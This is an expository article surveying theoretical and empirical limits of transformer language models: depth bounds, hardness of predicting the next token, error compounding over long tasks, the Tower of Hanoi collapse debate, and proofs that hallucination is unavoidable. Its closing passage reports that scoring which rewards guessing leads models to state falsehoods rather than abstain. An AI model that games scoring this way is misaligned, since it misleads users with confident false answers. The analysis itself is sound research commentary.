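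The result is correct, but it requires so little of the model that a lookup table with 1,857 entries could replace Llama in this arrangement. Lewandowski and colleagues also ran the experiment on untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. All runs succeeded once the network's vectors had 64 numbers.

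They conclude that models' failures at reasoning tasks cannot be caused by an inherent computational limit, and that training makes models easier to program without making them more powerful. This is right for a model inside their loop with a suitable program on the string. But a model that must answer an ordinary question within its window has no such loop, so the limits on depth and on the number of written steps still apply to it.

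### When the next symbol is hard to compute

A different argument starts with how much a model can compute before each token. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2020) showed that for some kinds of text, no model can compute the probability of the next symbol in polynomial time.

One example is a text consisting of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make the formula true. Checking a complete text is easy because it only requires substituting the values, but predicting the first value is hard because the symbol after the formula shows whether the formula has any solution. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest problems in NP.

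To see why, take any formula φ and add a new variable z at the front. The new formula is true exactly when z is true and φ holds, or when z and all the other variables are false. Setting every variable to false always satisfies it, so the text can always continue with a solution. But the first value, z, can be "true" only if φ has a solution. A model that assigned the right probability to that one symbol would have solved the satisfiability problem for φ.

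More training does not help, and a larger model helps only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Lin and colleagues assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of stored advice that depends only on the length of the input. Trained weights are advice of this kind. This assumption is stronger than P not equal to NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it. The theorem also shows that, for some texts, no such model can estimate the next-symbol probabilities even to within a constant factor.

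The difficulty comes partly from the order of writing. Someone who wants to produce such texts can choose the values first and then write a formula that they satisfy. In the same way, anyone can pick two large primes and multiply them, but a model that must write the product before the primes has to either factor the product or choose the primes before writing it. Lin and colleagues prove that models can produce exactly the valid texts of any problem in NP if they first write symbols that the reader never sees, as in hidden reasoning before a reply.

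Hidden symbols remove the obstacle when the model writes the whole text itself, because it can choose the values before it writes the formula. If the prompt contains an instance of a hard problem, such as a user's formula, the model cannot choose the values first, and a polynomial number of written steps still lets it solve only problems in P.

For other distributions, the next symbol is easy to predict. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) constructs a next-token model from a suitable compression scheme. The construction decodes random bit strings, called seeds, into texts, so that a text with a short code comes from many seeds. The seeds that lead to a given beginning form an interval, so the probability of that beginning is the interval's length divided by the total number of seeds. If Lin and colleagues' premise holds, their texts of formulas and solutions cannot have an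 efficient compression scheme of this kind.

Lin and colleagues also argued that large models could not reason perfectly, since no model of this kind ranks every logical truth above every contradiction. This claim is about the worst case, and people would not rank them all correctly either.

### The argument from fixed computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, drew a much broader conclusion from the amount of computation a transformer does per token. They estimate that for an input of N tokens, each a vector of d numbers, a transformer performs about N²d operations, whatever the question. Because a task that requires more operations cannot be done correctly in fewer, they conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt contains a task of complexity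 n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. By hallucinating, they mean giving wrong answers or reaching right ones by accident.

The proof's premise is true of a single token, but a model that writes T tokens repeats the calculation T times, and the proof doesn't account for the repetitions. One of the paper's examples is listing all strings of k symbols, which takes exponentially many steps. The list is also exponentially long, so a model that wrote it out would perform exponentially many calculations too and, like any computer, would run out of time or space.

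Matrix multiplication, another of the paper's examples, stays within the limit even for one token. The school method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The matrices have 2n² entries, so the prompt's length N is at least 2n² tokens. N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The same holds for another example in the paper, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points from a table of distances.

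The theorem also sets no minimum input size. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when a small Llama model processed a prompt of 17 tokens. A task with n = 16 that takes n³ steps needs only 4,096, so the model has more than enough operations, though it may still get the task wrong. It is limited by the number of operations that must happen one after another, which the TC0 theorem addresses.

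The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that for any time limit, a computer given more time can solve some problems it couldn't solve within the limit. The theorem doesn't show that a particular task is one of these problems. The running time of one known method doesn't show this either, because a faster method may exist. For example, large matrices can be multiplied faster than by the method taught in school.

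Sikka and Sikka also argue that models cannot check each other's work, because checking is often harder than the task. Their example is confirming that a route through a set of cities is the shortest. They would compare it with every other route, which for 20 cities means about 10¹⁷ routes. A well-known method from the 1960s instead stores the best way to reach each city through each subset of the others, and takes about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps. For very many cities, confirming that a route is the shortest still becomes intractable, as far as anyone knows. Many other checks are easy, such as testing whether a route is shorter than 500 kilometres or whether values satisfy a formula.

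The paper gives two reasons for doubting that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, escape the limit. The first is that the model still does the same amount of computation for each token, and a single token may require more. But a good chain of thought splits the problem into easy steps, as the cup problem shows, and polynomially many such steps are enough to solve any problem in P. The second is that the models' token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. This constraint is real, but it depends on the task, and a larger budget relaxes it. The paper leaves its analysis of reasoning models to later work and accepts that several models working together can do more than one.

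### With more tokens, programs and proof checkers

The TC0 bound applies to a model that must answer immediately. It still matters in practice because each written step is itself an immediate answer to a smaller question. If a model handles a thousand instructions in one step, without writing the intermediate arrangements, the limit on depth applies to that step.

Calling a program removes most of the remaining difficulty for tasks with a known method. A model can compute the parity of a billion bits by writing a few lines of code that work for any number of bits. The model only has to recognize the task and write the code correctly. Limits that apply to every computer remain, including undecidable problems and, if P and NP differ, the hardest cases of satisfiability.

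A proof checker can also help by rejecting every invalid proof. If the checker works correctly, the system never presents a false proof as valid. The checker doesn't make proofs easier to find, however, and the statement being proved must still express what the user meant. Repeated attempts with a checker can also produce a distribution of texts that no efficient model can produce alone. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves, assuming P is not equal to NP, that for some efficient language model and some efficient test, no efficient next-token model produces exactly the texts that pass. Trying again until a text passes does produce them, although it may take very long.

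### What training finds

These results about written steps concern what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. The early proofs that gradient descent can teach a transformer to use a chain of thought covered tasks such as parity, which are in TC0 and so do not strictly require one. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that gradient descent can also teach a transformer to solve problems like the cups problem, which are outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

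The model has one layer with soft attention and no information about positions. Its input is a list of statements, each defining one variable's value in terms of another's. The model must write the values one after another. At each step it needs to attend to exactly two places: the last value it wrote and the statement to apply to that value next.

How far this skill extends beyond the training length depends on the structure of the task. In one kind of task, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as when a dial with six positions turns by some number of places. A model trained on short problems of this kind also solves much longer ones. In the other kind, many actions have the same effect on the current state. If the state is the position of one cup among five, for example, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move it from the first place to the second. Training then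 leaves more attention on irrelevant statements, whose combined effect grows with the length of the problem, so the model handles only problems up to a constant factor longer than those in training. In experiments, Huang and colleagues found the same difference between a six-position cycle and permutations of five objects.

Self-training can help a model solve longer problems. The model solves problems twice as long as those it has learned, then trains on its own written solutions. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length, up to the maximum their set-up allows, and their experiments showed the same improvement. The method works because the model is still reliable at twice its training length, so its solutions are good enough to learn from.

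These guarantees apply to an artificial task in which each step follows one simple pattern. As in Kim and Suzuki's work on parity, the training data already contain the intermediate values. For most questions people ask a language model, the data do not include such a division into steps, and the proofs do not cover how training could discover one.

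## Claims that errors must grow with the length of a task

A long task offers more chances of error than a short one, and several critics have argued that language models must therefore fail once a task has enough steps. One version of the claim is a theorem about function composition, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to the next. To answer "What is the profession of John's mother?", a model must find John's mother in the prompt and then her profession. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if the prompt covers enough people.

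### Two lookups in one layer

The prompt in the theorem contains two lists. The first names the mother of each of n people, and the second assigns one of n professions to each of n possible mothers. The answer, the profession of John's mother, must appear at the token "John" in the question. One layer can find John's mother, because attention can use that token to search the first list. Finding her profession is harder, because a single layer gathers all its information at once and so has to collect professions before it has identified the mother.

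The proof turns this difficulty into a count of bits.

1. Divide the prompt among three people. Faye holds the list of professions, Grace holds the list of mothers, and Xavier holds the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.
2. Grace can simply send the mother's name. Faye does not know the name, so her message has to cover every mother. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, and identifying one of them takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier must answer wrongly for one of them when the question concerns an entry on which they differ.
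3. The three could use a transformer layer to find the answer. Each attention head adds up weighted vectors and divides by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into separate parts for Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. For each head, Faye therefore has to send only d numbers for her part of the vector and one for her part of the weights.
4. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits. The layer cannot answer every question correctly if

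H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Each layer of GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 heads that output 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, Faye's message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and n log₂ n first exceeds this at n = 14,350. The prompt would have to contain 28,700 facts, but GPT-3 accepts only 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any question that fits into GPT-3's prompt, even for a model with just one of its 96 layers. Peng and colleagues write that their limits take hold once n exceeds the model's dimensions, which are typically in the hundreds. This is about right for a single head, since GPT-3's numbers give a threshold of 258, but 96 heads together carry far more information.

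Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees some errors but not general failure. If the message falls R bits short, a random question about random lists gets a wrong answer with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n). This bound is about 10% for a GPT-3 layer and n = 20,000, and it never exceeds one third.

A second layer removes the difficulty, because it can use the name that the first layer found. Writing down the name before answering has the same effect. Peng and colleagues also proved that when a single layer has to apply a function over and over, it needs roughly as many written steps as there are applications, so writing one result per application is close to the best possible. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer result from transformers to state-space models, which read a text while updating a summary of fixed size.

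### The theorem for many layers

For models with several layers, Peng and colleagues had to rely on an unproved conjecture about computer memory. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, then proved a limit without any such premise, which Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, call a breakthrough. Their task chains L functions, so that each result becomes part of the input to the next function. A transformer with L layers cannot do this for a prompt of n tokens if

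Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The proof relies on each token attending only to earlier tokens. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the tokens that describe the last function to apply come first, and the model processes them without information from later tokens. For each layer in turn, the proof finds a large set of possible function tables that have the same effect on all later positions. After L layers, the set still contains tables that require different answers, and the model cannot distinguish them.

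For GPT-3, Hdp is 196,608. If the model had only two layers, the condition would require a prompt of at least 196,608²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,300 digits. For 96 layers, the exponent is about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

The proof is useful mainly for what it shows about depth. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do the task with very few parameters, and so can a one-layer transformer that writes L intermediate steps. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* concluded from these results that "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". If the problems can grow without limit, this is true of any fixed model that must answer without writing intermediate steps. But it does not explain why a chatbot gets a question about two facts wrong.

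### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based a more general argument on the way language models write. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and the model can never get back. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
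|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be correct. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his September 2025 slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He acknowledged in an interview that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

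The algebra is correct, but it sets no maximum length, because the error rate per token, e, can fall. The probability of success halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore write answers ten times as long with the same reliability. So small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains on measures such as METR's time horizons, which express ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

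Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. The formal version in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds a fourth, that only one response is correct. That assumption holds for a multiplication problem but not for an essay, which can continue acceptably in many ways.

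The error rate is unlikely to be constant, because most tokens in a text are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a formula with two rates, a higher one for the few key tokens that keep a text coherent and a much lower one for the rest. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 10 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 990 have a rate of 0.001%. The answer is right about 90% of the time. However, if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

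Dependence between errors can also make a large difference. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and has a 10% error rate per token when answering it, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is 1%, as in the first row of the table, yet at least 90% of its answers are right, however long they are.

### Correction and voting

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. In the online debate *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then falls as the text gets longer, contrary to the formula.

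Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state process, in which a model is either on track or off track. Suppose that at each step, a model on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model off track has a 10% chance of recovering. In the long run, the model must leave the track as often as it returns, so it is on track for 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%, of the time. This share stays the same however long the text becomes.

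Whether a model can recover from an error depends on the task. In a chain of thought, only the final answer has to be right, so the model can still correct an earlier mistake. If every token counts, as in a list of moves that a program checks one by one, a later correction comes too late. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument in a form that covers only such tasks, because it measures the distance between the model's text and the correct text and assumes that further tokens can never reduce it.

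One participant in the *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* debate defended LeCun's argument without using the formula. They argued that a model's probabilities always differ slightly from those of human text, so the model's output resembles its training data less and less as it gets longer, until the model has nothing in the data to guide it. Another participant replied that a text can be very improbable as a whole even if each step makes sense. The defender came to doubt that language models are doomed, but still expected them to have the most trouble in areas where people think in private, because published text in those areas contains few examples of people making and correcting mistakes. Reinforcement learning has since reduced the shortage of such examples for some tasks by training models on their own attempts.

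With a reliable external checker, a model can recover from errors in few extra attempts. If the checker catches every wrong step and the model tries again, 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1% take about 1,010 attempts on average. Where no checker exists, voting can help. Suppose a system asks the model for each step three times and takes the majority answer. A step then goes wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 74%, and with five votes per step it reaches 99%. This works only if the model's mistakes on repeated attempts are largely independent, because voting cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

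### Multiplication and zebra puzzles

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested how accuracy changes as a task gets longer. They chose tasks that require combining many small steps, such as multiplication and the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. It solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

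Dziri's team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications to find out whether it had seen too few examples. The trained model did very well on new problems of the sizes it had practised, which included three digits by three and two digits by four, but it was right only 2% of the time on four digits by three. Dziri interpreted this as evidence that GPT-3 had learned to match patterns, because a model that truly understood the task would have learned the general method.

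The experiment is good evidence that this training did not teach GPT-3 the general method, but it cannot show that no transformer could learn it. Quanta Magazine also describes work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which a transformer trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy when the input marked each digit's position. Without the marking, its accuracy was about 3%, so the input format caused a large part of that failure.

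### *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025, the leading models were reasoning models. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models had overcome the problem. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and checked each move with a simulator.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

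Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the analysis covered 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help.

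In Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate would produce much the same sudden fall to zero as a breakdown in reasoning. The following table assumes that a model gets each move right with probability 99%.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A model that is equally good at every move would thus go from success to almost certain failure when a few disks are added. The calculation does not explain why the chains of thought became shorter. Their shortening is better evidence that the models changed their behaviour on large puzzles, for instance by giving up.

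### The replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. He argued that most of the collapse came from the design of the tests. His strongest point is that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six pairs or more, so models scored zero on those. A revised version of the Apple paper still specifies the three-person boat. The objection is correct, but it does not affect the other three puzzles or river crossings with five pairs or fewer.

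Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. An early version of his reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. After commenters pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. He then argued that models choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If so, the models failed partly because they stopped early, which still matters to anyone who wants the whole list.

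He also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, though they may have recalled the program from their training data, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. The Apple experiment instead tested whether a model can carry out a method for hundreds of steps without a mistake.

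Lawsen also objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but finding the shortest solution to the block puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, so models may have attempted a harder task than the one being scored.

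### Carrying out a plan for many steps

Later experiments separated knowing a method from carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives models the plan and all the information they need, so they only have to repeat a simple step, such as looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Larger models repeated the step correctly more times than small ones, even when the small ones were perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. One cause was that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context, though reasoning models did not show this effect.

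*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the explanation for the collapse in Tower of Hanoi more directly. Models had to give the first moves for a puzzle with ten disks. The disks were labelled in random order so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, as in the Apple paper, and the results fitted a formula for small random errors that add up. The same formula fitted results on a task from *Faith and Fate*, in which models had to find the largest sum in a list without using two neighbouring numbers, even though the prompt spelled out the method. These results support LeCun's picture for tasks in which every step has to be right, although a good fit does not prove the cause.

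If small random errors are the cause, voting should prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, called MAKER, splits the task into single moves. For each move, it gives fresh copies of the model the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, and it keeps adding copies until one answer leads the others by three votes.

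Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. Take any sequence of votes that gives the wrong answer a lead of k. Swapping its right and wrong votes produces a sequence that gives the right answer the same lead. The first sequence is (e/(1 − e))ᵏ times as likely as the second. With e = 1% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about one move in a million, so the whole run succeeds about one time in three. With k = 4, it succeeds 99% of the time. Raising k by one makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per move.

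In the actual run, most moves were decided after three rounds of voting, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. A few moves needed many more votes, which suggests that the model's mistakes were not fully independent. To reduce such shared mistakes, MAKER also discards answers that look unreliable, such as those with the wrong format or an unusual length.

The language model answered one small question at a time, fairly reliably. Ordinary software passed the position from move to move, counted the votes and filtered the answers. People had divided the task into steps and written the rule into the prompt. The result refutes the claim that a system built on a language model must fail at long tasks, but it does not show that a model could work out the steps for a task that has no known method. In Tower of Hanoi, the current position contains everything needed to choose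 the next move, but work on a legal case or a large program can rarely be summarized so completely at each step.

Isolating the steps completely also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) compares this approach with working in one long context on Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, again with the method in the prompt. An isolated copy receives only the current position, so it cannot detect that an earlier move was a mistake. If the model usually gets a particular move wrong, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and no later step can correct it.

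Newer models still collapse when they work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles. It describes a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the position. Even a perfect model would run out of room, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview's context window of 1,048,576 tokens can hold the solution for 16 disks at ten tokens per move, but not for 17.

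## Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

People usually say a language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false, such as describing a court case that never happened. Several papers claim to prove that no method can eliminate hallucination, but they define it differently. Some count any response other than a single correct answer, even "I don't know". Others count only false statements and analyze how often a model makes them.

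### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It assumes that every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). A model hallucinates if it answers at least one question incorrectly no matter how many examples of f it has trained on. A "model" is any program that always finishes and returns an answer, so the result doesn't depend on the transformer architecture or, unlike the argument from fixed computation per token, on how much computation the program does.

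The proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. For a single model, it works as follows.

1. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. See how the untrained model answers s₀, and define the true answer f(s₀) as something else.
3. Train the model on s₀ and its true answer. See how it now answers s₁, and define f(s₁) as something else.
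4. Continue in the same way. After training on j examples, the model is always wrong about question sⱼ.

A program can compute f by running the model and changing its answer. To cover many models at once, the proof lists every model at every stage of its training and makes f(sₖ) differ from entry k's answer to sₖ. If f(sₖ) also differs from the answers of all earlier entries, then entry k is wrong about sₖ and every later question.

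This version needs a list that a program can produce. One program can list all polynomial-time models, which include current language models. No program can list all models that always finish, because f would then be such a model itself but differ from every model on the list. Xu and colleagues therefore handle these models one at a time, with a different f for each. Suzuki, He and colleagues proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many questions. Under that assignment, no program can answer every question acceptably, since such a program would be a model that never hallucinates.

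The proof also applies to a pocket calculator. If the calculator answers 4 to "2 + 2", we can choose an f that gives 5 as the true answer, and the calculator then hallucinates. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is unavoidable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. But they prove only that each model hallucinates on some f, not that the answers people actually want form such a function.

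They also name specific tasks that whole classes of programs cannot always do correctly. One is deciding which statements about whole numbers, addition and order are provable, which takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Another is deciding whether one formula of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. These limits apply to all computers. A program that replied "I don't know" to the hardest cases would still count as hallucinating, because that reply is not f(s).

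Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. They also exempt models that receive information about f from outside, for example from a database. This exemption depends on what the database contains, because a program with a fixed database is still a program, and the same proof can construct an f that the combined program gets wrong.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

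An infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. Infinitely many questions are longer than 20 words, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions asked. A model that failed only on those questions would satisfy the theorem, but its users would rarely see an error.

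Suzuki and colleagues proved that a training method can make the total probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the true answers are and however often each question comes up. Their result has three conditions:

- The training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions that the model will later face.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. Anyone who also knows how quickly long questions become rare can calculate a sufficient number in advance.

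The method in the proof stores every question it has seen with its answer, and returns a blank for any other question. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, far more than any training set could contain. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about the true answers.

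The result shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain frequent errors, which must come from the data, the training method or a lack of computation. It doesn't show that real models can reach low error rates. The memorizing program also never states a falsehood, because all its "hallucinations" are blanks, which most people would call declining to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

A bound on how often a model errs is more useful than a proof that it errs somewhere. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived such a bound for arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They define a hallucination as a false statement about such a fact, and they assume that the training data contain no errors and that the model writes without a prompt.

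The bound applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group together the statements that a language model produces with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group appear in real text with that probability on average.

Suppose that 20% of the arbitrary facts in new text are missing from the training data. A model that repeated only facts from its training data would produce them more often than they occur in real text, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model must therefore assign at least about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. Among these, false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model cannot distinguish between them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

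A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing share by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and dividing by the number of documents, n. A fact with probability p is absent from all n documents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing share. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to Turing's estimate. The two amounts differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare facts.

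If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 6.2/√n

Suppose a million documents contain one arbitrary fact each, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. Suppose also that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and that the model's miscalibration is 3%. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 = 0.1635, so at least 16% of the model's statements of this kind are false.

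The bound is much weaker when there are few possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. This makes the bound negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Despite the paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow from rules, as in arithmetic. The theorem draws the training data and the real text from the same distribution, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible because, with enough data from a fixed distribution, the share of facts seen only once shrinks towards zero, and so does Kalai and Vempala's bound.

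### From generating text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to prompts and to errors of every kind. The proof turns a model that generates text into a classifier by treating strings as valid if the model gives them a high probability. If this classifier is inaccurate, the text the model generates must contain errors.

Let V be the number of plausible strings that are valid and E the number that are errors. Half of a test consists of valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of errors, all equally likely. The model labels a string "valid" if it gives the string a probability above 1/E. Let m be the share of the test that it labels wrongly. Three steps link m to the error rate of the model's own text.

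1. Some errors lie above the threshold. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. These errors therefore contribute at least twice their share of the test to the error rate.
2. Some valid strings lie below the threshold. If they make up a share q of the training text, they make up q/2 of the test. The model gives all strings below the threshold a total probability of at least q − δ, where δ measures its miscalibration at this threshold. At most V/E of that can go to valid strings, because there are V of them with at most 1/E each. The remaining q − δ − V/E goes to errors.
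3. Adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

If a model mislabels 10% of the test, for example, about 20% of what it generates must be wrong, less the two corrections.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a common factor, rescale the total to 1, and show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, training can still lower the loss by adjusting the factor slightly. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence about the calibration in the theorems, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing free text.

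The inequality covers errors with different causes, one of which is a model too simple for the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and both prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

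Another cause is a lack of any pattern to learn, as with birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound that still works with 364 wrong answers. Let r be the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With r = 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% less δ.

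They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above r, so the bound is close to the best possible. The method memorizes the answers in the data. For an unseen question, it answers "I don't know" at the rate found in the training text, and otherwise guesses. People who write down a birthday usually know it, but a model that answers as often as they do, without knowing what they know, is usually wrong.

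### Abstaining, and tests that reward guessing

A model can avoid hallucination if "I don't know" counts as a valid reply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because its probabilities don't match those of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants.

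Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

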